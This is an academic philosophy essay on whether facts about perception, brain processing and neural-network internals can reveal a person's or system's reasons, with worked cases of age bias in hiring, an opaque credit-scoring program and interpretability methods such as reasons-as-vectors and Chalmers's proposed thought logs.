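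Their main argument is a dilemma for anyone who thinks justification requires consciousness. If consciousness is not a matter of what a state does in the mind, its power to justify looks like a brute fact, and nobody has explained why unconscious states lack a similar power. If it is a matter of what a state does, none of the leading theories identifies a feature that seems relevant to justification. On one theory, a state is conscious when the person is suitably aware of being in it. But the thought "I see red" doesn't seem to make seeing red any better evidence that something is red. On another, a state is conscious when it is available to many systems in the brain. But a state can influence many others without justifying them. A narcissist's high opinion of herself, for example, may affect everything she thinks without being a good reason for any of it.

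Smithies's point about reflection responds to the first half of the dilemma by giving consciousness a role that unconscious states can't fill. Whether it succeeds depends on the disputed principle that anyone with a justification is also justified in believing that she has that justification. In *Two dogmas of empirical justification*, Lyons goes further than Berger and his colleagues and denies that conscious experiences justify perceptual beliefs.

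### Four kinds of access

"Awareness" can mean at least four things in this debate, and each is a separate condition that a justifying state might have to meet.

- A state is **conscious** if there is something it is like to be in it.
- It is **accessible to reflection** if the person can find out by reflecting that she is in it.
- It is **integrated** if it can combine with a wide range of her other beliefs to lead to new ones.
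- It is **statable** if she can put it into words as her reason.

A baby may consciously see a drop but be unable to reflect on it or mention it. The woman's memory of this morning's measurements is not conscious while she is thinking about lunch, but it meets the other three conditions. Heck describes a mental map that someone revises without noticing. If such a map is possible, a state can be partly integrated without meeting any of the other conditions. Because Stich's subdoxastic states lack both consciousness and integration, it is easy to assume that the two always go together.

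Philosophers require different combinations of these for a perception to justify a belief:

| Position | Conscious | Accessible to reflection | Integrated | Statable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDowell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dretske | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Smithies | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Peacocke | Yes | No | No | No |
| Burge, on entitlement | No | No | No | No |
| Goldman | No | No | No | No |

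Graham and Pedersen (2020), in *Dretske & McDowell on perceptual knowledge, conclusive reasons, and epistemological disjunctivism*, describe the difference between the top two rows. The American philosopher Fred Dretske and McDowell both think that knowledge requires reasons that exclude error, but only McDowell thinks that we must be able to give them. Berger and his colleagues object to that requirement because a squirrel can have good reason to believe that a predator is near. Smithies agrees, since he allows that animals and infants know things through conscious experience. His reflection requirement is that a person always has justification to believe that she is justified, even if she cannot form that belief.

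Experimenters can test statability by asking, and GY says that he is guessing. They can test access to reflection by checking whether his confidence rises and falls with his accuracy. The betting experiments do this, although Persaud and his colleagues presented them as a measure of awareness. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes a simulation in which researchers cut a neural network's first-layer signals to a hundredth of their strength. The network still classified images well, but its confidence no longer predicted which answers were right. We can explain this result without supposing that the network lost an experience.

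In another experiment bearing on integration, Persaud and Cowey asked GY which part of his blind field, upper or lower, did not contain a grating. With a high-contrast grating, he wrongly chose its actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as when they asked him where it was (64%). He apparently could not combine the information with a simple instruction to choose the other place. Phillips suggests instead that GY chose the location with the stronger signal unless he was sure he saw something. P.S. seems to have been better at combining information, if her choices really did depend on recognising a fire.

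Consciousness is the hardest of the four to test, because the evidence for it consists of reports, bets and choices that also depend on the other three. Even with a perfect test, we would not know which of the four justification requires, but we could learn what each answer would commit its defenders to. If GY has no relevant experience, for example, Smithies has to say that the information behind his best performances gives him no direct reason to believe anything.

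The computation of depth meets none of the four conditions. It is also less closely connected to the woman's beliefs than the unseen flames are to P.S.'s. Berger and his colleagues assume that P.S. herself perceived the flames, and take no position on whether the processes that lead to a perception can be rational or irrational. Someone could therefore accept everything they say about unconscious perception and still agree with McDowell that the processing that produces it does not justify any belief.

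## What facts about processing can show about a person's reasons

A recruiter turns down a 58-year-old applicant who has four years' experience in the trade, and says that four years is not enough. Her employer has been testing her. It has mixed 400 invented applications in with the real ones, all alike except for the applicant's age and experience, and counted how many of them she invited to interview:

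| | Aged 35 | Aged 58 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years' experience | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| 12 years' experience | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

Being 58 lowers an applicant's chances by 20 percentage points at either level of experience. The recruiter didn't know this and thinks it can't be right. The process by which a date of birth lowers an applicant's chances doesn't justify her decision. But it might help to show why she turned the man down, since something can be evidence of a person's reason without being a reason itself.

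### Persons and gases

Hornsby denies that any theory of the brain re-explains what persons do in the way that the kinetic theory re-explains what the gas laws explain. When we explain that someone moved her hand because she had a reason to, we show that moving it made sense. A description of her nerves and muscles does not show the same thing in finer detail, because it leaves out the person who had the reason.

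Hornsby argues for this from an old difficulty in Descartes, who thought that the soul moves the body by way of a gland in the middle of the brain. The soul wants to move a hand, but an agent who moves one thing by means of another has to know how the second affects the first, as someone does who rings a bell by pulling a rope. Souls know nothing about glands. If the soul instead moves the hand directly, it seems to have a magical power over distant objects. Hornsby thinks that philosophers who replace the soul with a piece of the brain face the same difficulty, because that piece is also some distance from the hand and also lacks knowledge of how the nerves in between work. She concludes that the right answer to "How does she move her hand?" may be "She just can", and that we find people acting for reasons only when we look at whole people.

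Hornsby anticipates the obvious reply that nobody credits a piece of brain with intentions. Agents need to know how their means work, but a cause can produce its effect without any knowledge, as when a spark sets fire to petrol. Hornsby answers that the account then has no agent in it. That seems right, but it shows only that describing a brain is not the same as describing someone who acts for a reason. Facts about the brain may still be evidence of a person's reasons, just as a detective may learn a motive from a bank statement that doesn't describe one.

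Hornsby's view leaves room for some kinds of evidence. She accepts that what people do depends on what they think, so that someone who had thought a different bus went to Westminster would have got on that one. The employer's test has the same form. It shows what the recruiter would have done if she had read a different age, and Hornsby could accept it because it describes the recruiter as a whole person who reads files and makes decisions. Hornsby would have more reason to resist a claim to have found the recruiter's reason in a brain scan. She doesn't think the structure of a person's thinking has to reappear in the workings of the brain, so a scan that found no trace of the thought "four years is not enough" would not show that the recruiter never had it.

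### Having a reason and acting on it

In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for changing their minds with his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Davidson (2001) notes in *Essays on Actions and Events* that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason.

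Davidson gives the example of a driver who comes to a turn and raises his arm. The driver knows that he should signal and that raising an arm is how to do it. Davidson's opponents thought we could explain the movement by redescribing it as signalling, which relates it to the rules of the road. Davidson objects that this explains the movement only if the driver raised his arm because he wanted to signal. If he was waving to a friend, he still had a reason to signal, and that reason would have made his movement just as sensible. Davidson concludes that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the action, since nobody had offered a better account of the word "because".

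The same argument applies to belief. The woman who measured the table this morning has a good reason to think that the cup is nearer, but she thinks so because it is blue, which is a bad reason. The colour is the basis of her belief because it sustains the belief. The recruiter may likewise think both that the man has too little experience and that he will soon retire, and either thought would make it seem sensible to turn him down. We can't find out which one moved her by asking which is more sensible.

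Hornsby agrees with Davidson that reasons make a difference to what people do, but they disagree about what the causes are. Davidson holds that when someone comes to believe or want something, that event is also a physical event, which a neuroscientist could describe in other terms. Hornsby denies this. Davidson also thinks that no strict laws connect the psychological descriptions with the physical ones, so nobody could deduce from a perfect map of the recruiter's brain that she was thinking about experience. But evidence doesn't require strict laws. No strict law connects yawning with boredom, yet a speaker who sees half the audience yawn has some evidence that they are bored.

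A bigger problem is that a desire and a belief can cause a movement without being the person's reason for it. Davidson describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement and would have made sense of it, but he didn't let go for that reason, or even on purpose. So someone who had traced every cause of the recruiter's decision would still have to say which of them worked in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. *Reasons for Action* (2011) complains that his account has made it hard to see where the agent's own reasons come into the explanation, and offers a more formal one in its place.

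### The interface problem

Bermúdez coined the term "interface problem" for the question of how everyday psychological explanations relate to lower-level ones. Jurjako (2025), in *How general are Marr's levels of analysis?*, quotes some of his puzzles, such as how an explanation by beliefs and desires fits with one by the activity of populations of neurons. Bermúdez accepts that the two kinds of explanation differ, but he doubts that personal-level explanation is autonomous. Many philosophers allow that facts about a person's parts explain vertically how she is able to do what she does. Bermúdez thinks some central personal-level phenomena also need horizontal explanations that cross the levels, in which an event in a subsystem is part of the history that led to what she did.

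For example, a man who has had a stroke may leave all the food on the left side of his plate, although he is hungry and likes what is there. Nothing he believes or wants explains why he stopped eating, so the explanation has to mention the damage. Hornsby could reply that this is a breakdown, and that subpersonal facts naturally provide the explanation when reasons cannot. The recruiter is a harder case for Hornsby because nothing in the recruiter has broken down. The recruiter may well have had a reason, but something else seems to have influenced her as well.

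Bermúdez distinguished autonomist, functionalist and co-evolutionary models of how the personal and subpersonal levels are related. Functionalists expect a person's beliefs to correspond to states of her subsystems, and co-evolutionists expect theories at the two levels to revise each other. Drayson thinks that only the functionalist model addresses Dennett's distinction between the levels. In *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, Marko Jurjako replies that Dennett took all three attitudes in his 1969 book. Dennett was an autonomist about pain. He was a co-evolutionist about awareness, since he split the ordinary notion in two and tied one half to whether information reaches a subsystem for speech. And he was a functionalist about reasons, since he wrote that something is "my real reason" only if the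 information processing that causes my action includes an event with that content.

If Dennett was right about reasons, facts about processing could settle the recruiter's case. Either one of the events that led to her decision had the content that the man had too little experience, or none did, and a good enough science of the brain could look for such an event. But Dennett's claim is bold. Someone who takes an umbrella because it is raining acts partly on the belief that umbrellas keep off rain, and it is far from obvious that any event with that content occurs in her at the time. Jurjako makes a good case that the distinction itself leaves all three models open. That is a reason not to rule any of them out by definition, but it doesn't show which is true of reasons.

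In his earlier article, Jurjako hoped to connect the levels through the free energy principle, which holds that a person's decisions and the activity of her neurons are both ways of keeping free energy low. According to Simpson and Valente (2026), in *The philosophy of José Luis Bermúdez*, Bermúdez grants that this may help explain the interface but doubts that it supplies the definite procedures that Marr's kind of analysis needs. The principle does little to show why the recruiter turned the man down because, if true, it applies to her whether her reason was his experience or his age.

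### Reasons that nobody has in mind

A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason for this, because the chick then gets all the food its foster parents bring, but the chick doesn't know the reason and nothing inside the chick represents it. In his later work Dennett called such reasons free-floating rationales. Natural selection favoured this behaviour because of its benefit, long before any biologist identified it. Parts of organisms have such rationales too. There is a reason why the nervous system relies more on touch when vision is noisy, even though neurons don't consider reasons.

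Such rationales count in favour of an arrangement and help to explain it, but they are nobody's motivating reasons. Suppose the recruiter earns a bonus for each hire who stays five years, younger people stay slightly more often, and the bonuses have shaped her habits without her noticing. There is then a reason for her habit of passing over older applicants, and the habit explains some of her decisions, but it doesn't follow that she turns anyone down for that reason. Jurjako notes that personal-level explanations can cite habits and character traits as well as beliefs and desires, so we can attribute the habit to her without attributing an opinion about older workers.

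Dennett might not draw the line so sharply. On his later view, we can treat anything, even a chess computer or a thermostat, as having beliefs and desires if doing so helps us predict it. "She looks for experience and prefers younger people" predicts the recruiter's invitations better than "She looks for experience". Hornsby objects that this view erases the difference between having a belief and behaving as if one had it. Hornsby's word processor behaves as if it believed that she wanted a capital letter after every full stop, but it believes nothing. The difference matters in the recruiter's case because a habit and a considered policy could produce the same table of invitations, and her employer would need to deal with them differently.

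### What the employer can learn

Facts about how the recruiter reaches her decisions could show that she has a certain capacity, give her a defeater, or help settle which of two reasons she acted on.

There is good evidence that the recruiter can pick out experience in a file and respond to it, since her invitation rate rises by 30 percentage points when applicants have 12 years' experience instead of 4. She needs this capacity to turn anyone down for lacking experience. If her invitation rate hadn't risen at all, we would have strong reason to doubt her explanation. We would also doubt it if eye tracking showed that she never looked at this man's work history. Hornsby gives subpersonal psychology this task of explaining how people are able to do what they do. But people don't use all their capacities all the time, so the recruiter's ability to respond to experience doesn't show that she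 was responding to it here.

Seeing the table also gives her a defeater. It is an undercutting one, like the news that one is looking into a stereoscope, because the table contains no information about this applicant's abilities. But she now knows that she marks people down for something she doesn't think matters, so she ought to read his file again, even if she doesn't know how his age affected her or whether it did this time. McDowell can accept this, because she now knows the fact and can reason with it. A reliabilist would add that her judgements of older applicants were already less well justified before she knew.

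It is much harder to say which reason she acted on. She turned down 80 of the 100 invented applicants who were 58 and had four years' experience. Her decisions on the younger group suggest she would have invited about 40 of the 100 if they had been 35, so age made the difference for between 20 and 40 of the 80 she turned down. If the real applicant is like the invented ones, the chance that he missed the interview because of his age is between 25% and 50%. The employer could learn more by sending her the real applicant's file again a month later with a different date of birth. If she invited him this time, his age probably made the difference.

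For some purposes that would be enough. In 2009 the US Supreme Court held that a worker who sues for age discrimination must prove that the employer would not have acted as it did but for his age. Proving this would not identify her reason, though, because his age could have made the difference in several ways. She may have turned him down because she thought he would soon retire, in which case what she told her employer was false. Or his age may have changed how his experience looked to her, so that four years seemed meagre in a man of 58 but would have seemed respectable in a man of 35. Then she did turn him down because his experience seemed meagre, as she says, and like Jill looking at Jack's face, she is mistaken only about where the impression came from. Or the date of birth may have made her lose interest and skim the rest of the file, as a headache might have, in which case his age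 affected her decision but was not her reason for it.

The employer could test these possibilities by asking her to score each applicant's experience before she decides. If she gives the same four years a lower score when the applicant is 58, his age is changing her view of his experience. If the scores stay the same and only her decisions change, her stated reason probably doesn't fully explain them. A record of her eye movements would show whether she skims. These measurements can favour one account of her reason over another. But Hornsby is right that the accounts themselves come from our understanding of what might make sense to a recruiter, and that without them nobody would know what to measure.

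### Four identical pairs of stockings

"Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes the best-known experiment on people in the recruiter's position. Under the guise of a consumer survey, the experimenters laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. From left to right, 12% chose the first pair, 17% the second, 31% the third and 40% the last. If position made no difference, chance would produce a spread this uneven only about 1.4% of the time. When asked for their reasons, people cited features such as the knit or the sheerness, and nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position might have influenced them, virtually everyone denied it.

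Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They argued that when someone asks us why we made a choice, we answer from general ideas about what influences such choices. Our answers are right when those ideas happen to be right, and an outsider with the same ideas would explain our choices about as accurately.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that much of the evidence compares what individuals say about themselves with differences between groups. In the stocking study, for example, an even spread would have had 13 people choosing each position, so position may have changed as few as 11 of the 52 choices. Many of the people who denied its influence may have been right.

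Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a different problem in a 2014 review. Shoppers probably examine such a row from left to right and compare each new pair with their favourite so far, so position would affect the choice only by fixing the order of comparison. Suppose that nobody cares about position and that each new pair has an even chance of seeming better than the current favourite. The last pair has to win only one comparison, so it should get half the choices. The third has to win two, so it should get a quarter, and the first two should get an eighth each. For 52 people, that makes 6.5, 6.5, 13 and 26. The actual numbers were 6, 9, 16 and 21, and the difference could easily be chance.

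On this account, each shopper chose a pair because its knit seemed better, and she was right to deny that its position was her reason. The knit was not better, so she had no good reason to prefer that pair, but a motivating reason can rest on a mistake. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the shoppers were right about the basis of their choices, since someone who grabbed the last pair and thought of the knit only when the interviewer asked would have given the same answer. It does show that a reason given sincerely and confidently may leave out something that affected the choice.

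Another 1977 study, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, casts more doubt on people's reports of what influenced them and is closer to the recruiter's case. Students read an application for a job at a crisis centre, in versions that differed in details such as whether the applicant was attractive, had good grades or had spilled coffee at her interview. They then rated her and said how much each detail had influenced them. For most of the ratings, their answers bore little relation to the influences the researchers measured, but closely matched the guesses of other people who had only been told about the details. The students were accurate about what influenced their ratings of her intelligence, but so were the people who guessed, presumably because everybody knows that good grades make someone seem intelligent.

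So if the recruiter is only now working out why she turned the man down, her answer may be little better than a colleague's guess, but it may be worth more if she remembers what she thought at the time. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to during a task, and go wrong mainly when a later question makes them infer something they have forgotten or never noticed. If the recruiter wrote "only four years" in the margin as she read, the note is good evidence that she was thinking about his experience before anyone asked her to defend the decision. His age may still have influenced her, since she might not have written the note about a 35-year-old with the same experience.

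## Do the internal states of a neural network reveal reasons?

The recruiter's employer can send her invented applications, but can't change one of her thoughts halfway through a decision to see whether she still turns the man down. Researchers can do something very similar to an artificial neural network, which consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted signals from other neurons and outputs a number, its activation. In a causal intervention, a researcher overwrites some of the activations while the network is running and checks whether its output changes. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain outputs by the features and mechanisms inside a network, relies heavily on such experiments. They can show what caused an output, but philosophers disagree about whether they can also show what reason there was for it.

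### Lucie's mortgage

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) begins with a woman called Lucie, who applies to her bank online for a mortgage. The bank turns her down within minutes because a program called SmartCredit has given her a very low credit score of 550. No human takes part in the decision.

If a loan officer had turned Lucie down, she could have asked why, and the officer might have answered that she missed several payments last year. People give and defend reasons like this without knowing anything about their own brains. In the closing pages of their book, Cappelen and Dever tentatively conclude that studying a network's computations will never lead to the space of reasons. McDowell reaches a similar conclusion about the visual system's computations.

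The comparison with the officer shows that a person can justify a decision without knowing anything about her brain, but such knowledge can still be relevant. The officer may be wrong about what moved her, as the recruiter may have been. Facts about processing can then reveal a capacity, supply a defeater or help to settle which of two reasons someone acted on, without being justifications themselves.

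The two cases also differ in that the officer can answer Lucie's question, whereas SmartCredit only gives a number. Lucie could still learn which entries affected her score by resubmitting the form with one entry changed at a time. If her score rises to 640 without the missed payments but stays at 550 with a different postcode, the payments made a difference and the postcode probably didn't. She would learn this without looking inside the program, but the comparison with the officer doesn't rule out that an engineer could learn the same sort of thing by looking inside.

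Cappelen and Dever are also cautious because they think that what a network's states represent depends partly on its history and surroundings, a view close to Burge's anti-individualism. If they are right, we could not tell from a complete list of SmartCredit's activations alone that 550 is about creditworthiness. An engineer who also knows how the bank trained and uses the program could still work this out.

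A banker might think that a score of 550 can be evidence that Lucie will not repay without having any content, just as the rings in a tree trunk are evidence of the tree's age without representing it. Cappelen and Dever call this the No-Content-Just-Evidence view and argue against it. One difficulty is that tree rings can mislead a forester, but they cannot be wrong about the tree's age. When Lucie complains that her score is wrong, she assumes that it represents her as a bad risk. The bank could stop treating the score as a representation and say only that people with scores like hers often default. It would then have to explain why it is justified in relying on the score when nobody can say how the program arrived at it.

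### Relying on a score that nobody can explain

Durán's computational reliabilism, an externalist account of algorithms, extends Goldman's idea to machines. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that most of its outputs are true. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), the theory responds to two sorts of opacity. A deep network involves so many variables and operations that nobody can tell which were crucial to a given output, and people could not make sense of them all anyway. *Grounds for trust* (2019), an earlier statement of the theory, defines this opacity relative to a person. A justification is opaque to someone who cannot reach or check its steps, usually because there are too many for the time she has.

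Someone who can't check the steps can look for signs of reliability instead. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) lists three kinds: the technical quality of the algorithm's design and maintenance, the scientific knowledge that went into it, and how well it meets what scientific and public communities require before accepting such a system. The bank could examine all three without asking how SmartCredit arrived at 550 for Lucie.

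Durán argues that transparency can even mislead. Suppose an algorithm classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. If access to its inner workings were enough to justify its classifications, people could be justified in believing that a suspect is a criminal because the algorithm classified them as one, even if the indicators show that it is unreliable. This is a good objection to treating access as sufficient. But access can also expose unreliability, for instance by revealing that the classification depends on the lighting in the photographs.

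Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take the opposing view, that a track record is the wrong sort of reason to believe a network's predictions. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they compare a network that gives predictions without explanations to an oracle. We may believe an oracle because it has usually been right, but that reason is extrinsic, since it has nothing to do with the subject of the prophecy. They think interpretability researchers should base their belief in a prediction on the explanation inside the network.

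A track record may well be enough for the bank's purposes, although the generality problem returns. A program that is right about 95% of all applicants may be right about only 70% of those who, like Lucie, moved to the country recently. The bank also needs to know what to do if an experienced officer thinks Lucie is a good risk. It could defer to the more reliable of the two, but it would then need figures for the officer too. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* concludes that computational reliabilism cannot yet settle such disagreements. In any case, Lucie wanted to know what counted against her, and she can't learn that from an accuracy figure.

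### Reasons as lists of numbers

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, try to identify reasons directly from a network's activations. They start from the facts that one reason for belief can support several claims, that reasons differ in strength, and that they can work against each other. This suggests that reasons combine like physical forces, so they represent a reason as a vector, a list of numbers. Each number measures how strongly the reason favours one possible situation, or "world". For a neuron, the worlds are sample inputs with their correct labels, and the numbers are the neuron's activations on those inputs.

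Let b be the probability that someone gives to each world beforehand, and let xₖ be the neuron's activation in world wₖ. A proposition A is the set of worlds in which it is true. Updating b by the reason x gives A the probability

(b ∗ x)(A) = Σ exp(xₖ) b(wₖ) over the worlds in A ÷ Σ exp(xₖ) b(wₖ) over all worlds

The strength with which the neuron "speaks for" A is half the logarithm of the factor by which the update multiplies the odds of A:

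strength = ½ ln [odds of A after the update ÷ odds of A before]

Suppose the worlds are four of the bank's past customers, all equally probable at the start, and the first two defaulted. A neuron in SmartCredit has activations of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for the four customers, in that order.

| Customer | Defaulted? | Probability before | Activation | exp(activation) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
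| 1 | Yes | 25% | 2 | 7.39 | 61.0% |
| 2 | Yes | 25% | 1 | 2.72 | 22.5% |
| 3 | No | 25% | 0 | 1 | 8.3% |
| 4 | No | 25% | 0 | 1 | 8.3% |

The probability of default rises from 50% to about 83%. The odds were 1 to 1 and are now (e² + e) to 2, or about 5 to 1, so

strength = ½ ln((e² + e)/2) ≈ 0.81

A neuron with a strength of zero makes no difference to the probability of default, and one with a negative strength counts against default. Reasons combine by addition. If a second neuron has activations 0, 0, 1 and 2, its strength is −0.81. Adding its activations to the first neuron's gives 2, 1, 1 and 2, which has a strength of exactly zero, so the two reasons cancel out.

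### Digits and film reviews

Hornischer and Leitgeb first applied this to LeNet, a classic network that identifies handwritten digits. They trained it to more than 99% accuracy and used 1,024 test images as the worlds. Neurons in the early layers provided only weak reasons for or against the proposition "The input depicts digit 3", while neurons in the later layers provided stronger ones. One neuron provided a reason for a 3 with a strength of 2.36, which multiplies the odds by about 112 and would raise the probability of a 3 from 10% to about 93%.

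They then tested whether these strengths were faithful to the network, meaning that intervening on the neurons would change the output as the strengths predicted. In one experiment, they tried to make the network stop giving the correct digit. For images of a 3, they took the 20 neurons in a late layer that counted most strongly against 3 and replaced each activation a with m − 3a, where m is that neuron's average. If a neuron averages 0.5 and is currently at −2, this moves it to 6.5. After this change, the network never answered "3" for these images, and the intervention was equally successful for every other digit except 1.

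In a harder experiment, they tried to steer the network to a particular wrong answer. They changed the 20 neurons that most strongly supported the chosen digit, by a somewhat larger amount than before. This worked about 60% of the time, except when the chosen digit was 3, 4 or 9.

The second result is better evidence, despite its lower success rate. A network scrambled into answering at random would also miss the correct digit about nine times in ten, but it would give the chosen digit only about one time in ten. The changes show that these neurons can control the answer, but because the changes are large, they show less clearly how much each neuron contributes when nobody interferes.

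Training the network to have stronger reasons made it easier to steer. Hornischer and Leitgeb added a penalty that grows as each output neuron's strength for its own digit falls, and steering then succeeded 60% to 80% of the time for every digit. The network was also more accurate on images deliberately altered to cause mistakes. At the higher of two reported noise levels, it was right 44.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for a normally trained network.

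They also tried the method on a small language model that classified extracts from film reviews as positive or negative with 91.2% accuracy. By changing only ten neurons, they reversed 97.9% of its correct "positive" answers and 98.6% of its correct "negative" ones. This test is easier than steering to one digit out of ten because there are only two possible answers, and they changed neurons in the last layer, just before the model produces its answer. But the result suggests that the method is not limited to digits.

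### Evidence, cause and motive

Suppose SmartCredit's neuron responds to missed payments. Its activation may then be a normative reason for someone who knows about it. An auditor who sees that the neuron is highly active has evidence that the customer will default, just as a forester who counts a tree's rings has evidence of its age. But the calculation can be applied to anything that yields a number for each world, such as the height of the mercury in a thermometer, so the calculation alone can't distinguish a thinker's reasons from useful signs.

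The calculation also doesn't show whether the bank ought to hold something against Lucie. A neuron that responded to her postcode could have the same activations, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and so the same strength. To look for unfairness, Hornischer and Leitgeb trained networks to predict people's incomes from census data for Alabama, then compared the strength of the network's reasons for favourable predictions for men and women. In one version, they trained two copies of the same network and penalised only one for this difference. That copy ended up with the smaller difference and predicted incomes equally well. The researchers themselves decided that fairness meant sex should make no difference.

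The exact strengths also call for some caution. Many networks use neurons that output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. If an engineer doubles everything that feeds into such a neuron and halves the weights on its outgoing connections, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. But the activations in the example become 4, 2, 0 and 0, and the strength rises from 0.81 to ½ ln((e⁴ + e²)/2) ≈ 1.72. With some other activations, the sign changes too. So the strength can't simply measure how much the neuron influences the output.

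We can call these states explanatory reasons because of the interventions. Like the reasons Davidson had in mind, an activation in LeNet that is evidence of a 3 both supports the answer "3" and helps to cause it. The date of birth that may have made the recruiter skim a file helped to cause her decision, but it wasn't evidence of the applicant's ability.

But Davidson's climber shows that this is not enough, and a motivating reason must also belong to someone. Hornischer and Leitgeb themselves describe having a reason as an agent's attitude to a proposition. A neuron has no attitudes, and the calculation doesn't show that the whole network has any. Whether some models are agents is a further question, but LeNet surely isn't one, so its neurons provide explanatory reasons for its answers, and evidence that a person could use, but no motivating reasons.

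### From concepts to thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) thinks that researchers should try to find a network's attitudes to propositions. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we know the proposition, we still need to know whether the system has it as a goal, takes it to be true, or is only supposing it.

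Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, an automatic record of a system's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A more ambitious version would also log reasons, by linking one attitude to a later one whenever the first plays a substantial role in forming the second. If SmartCredit had attitudes, its log might link a judgement that Lucie missed two payments to a judgement that she will probably default. Lucie could have learned much the same from the officer.

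The project grew out of a 1974 thought experiment in which the philosopher David Lewis imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, desires and means. Davidson's interpreter had to do this from behaviour alone. Chalmers starts from the computational facts about a network, which researchers can know almost completely, and adds facts about its surroundings where they matter. This partly addresses Cappelen and Dever's point that content depends on more than internal states. Chalmers also thinks that a description such as "the clear liquid around here" can replace "water" for many purposes.

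To infer a network's attitudes from its computations, we need a theory of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. Most theories appeal to information, use, or both. A state carries information about something if it varies with that thing, and its use is the effect it has. Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, has internal states that meet both criteria. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how researchers trained 64 probes, one for each square, which were simple classifiers with only the network's activations as input. The probes classified each square almost perfectly as empty, holding a piece of the player about to move, or holding one of the opponent's. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board,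 the network predicted moves that suited the altered board.

Having information and using it correspond roughly to having a reason and basing a belief on it. The woman who measured the table had good evidence that the cup was nearer but relied on its colour. Similarly, a probe might show that an internal state of SmartCredit registers Lucie's steady income, while an intervention shows that changing this state makes no difference to her score. The program would then have information in her favour but not use it.

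Chalmers admits that no existing method comes close to producing a thought log. Probes find only the propositions that researchers thought to look for, and building them requires researchers to know which propositions are true. Probes also don't obviously apply to goals. Another method lets researchers edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower was in Rome would normally make the connection in both directions.

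Chalmers agrees with Hornsby that a complete account of a system's algorithm would not explain why the system did what it did, though it might predict everything the system does. He thinks the system's attitudes explain this, and that we can work them out from its computations and surroundings. This seems right for some attitudes, if we can find a good enough theory of content. It is less clear that we can work out reasons this way, because the links in Chalmers's log record only that one attitude helped to form another, and the climber's log would contain such links too.

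### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models have three kinds of understanding: they form concepts, connect them into facts about the world, and sometimes discover a principle behind many facts. But models also tend to solve a problem by several mechanisms at once, so even a perfect log might contain no short answer to Lucie's question.

A network trained on addition with a modulus of 113 provides their best case of a principle. In this arithmetic, sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. At first the network memorised its examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Inside, researchers found a method that treats numbers as rotations around a circle. It gives each possible answer c a score that depends on

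cos(2πk(55 + 71 − c)/113)

where k is how many times faster than the slowest circle this one turns. On the slowest circle the correct answer barely beats its neighbours, while faster circles separate neighbours well but also favour some distant numbers. Combining the circles solves both problems. With k = 1 and k = 20, for example, the scores are:

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
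| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 109 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

The actual network combined five such frequencies. It had replaced a table of separate facts with a procedure that relies on how addition works, and we hope to find something like this when we ask whether someone understands arithmetic. McDowell could reply that a pocket calculator also follows a sound procedure but understands nothing. Beckmann and Queloz claim only that the network's internal structure plays a role analogous to that of human understanding, which seems fair, since nobody programmed the procedure into the network.

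Large language models are usually less tidy. When Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated the sum at about 92, another computed its last two digits, 95, and a third computed its last digit, 5. None of these gives the answer by itself. A credit-scoring network might similarly combine thousands of weak indications, each worth a fraction of a point. An accurate account of why Lucie scored 550 would then be a very long list, and any reason short enough to put in a letter would omit most of it.

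When mechanisms operate in parallel, one can also respond to a good reason while others determine the output. Beckmann and Queloz cite experiments in which a model contained a circuit that correctly handled the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms, which responded to how plausible the statements were, outweighed it. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples and institutions than a valid one about apples and fruit. A researcher who found only the logical circuit would wrongly conclude that the model accepts arguments just because they are valid.

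### Reading the inside together with behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) think, in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, that internal states are too ambiguous to interpret without observing what a system does in many contexts. A probe trained to detect truth might instead be detecting what experts widely believe, since the two mostly coincide in the training sentences. One early probe for truth, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones.

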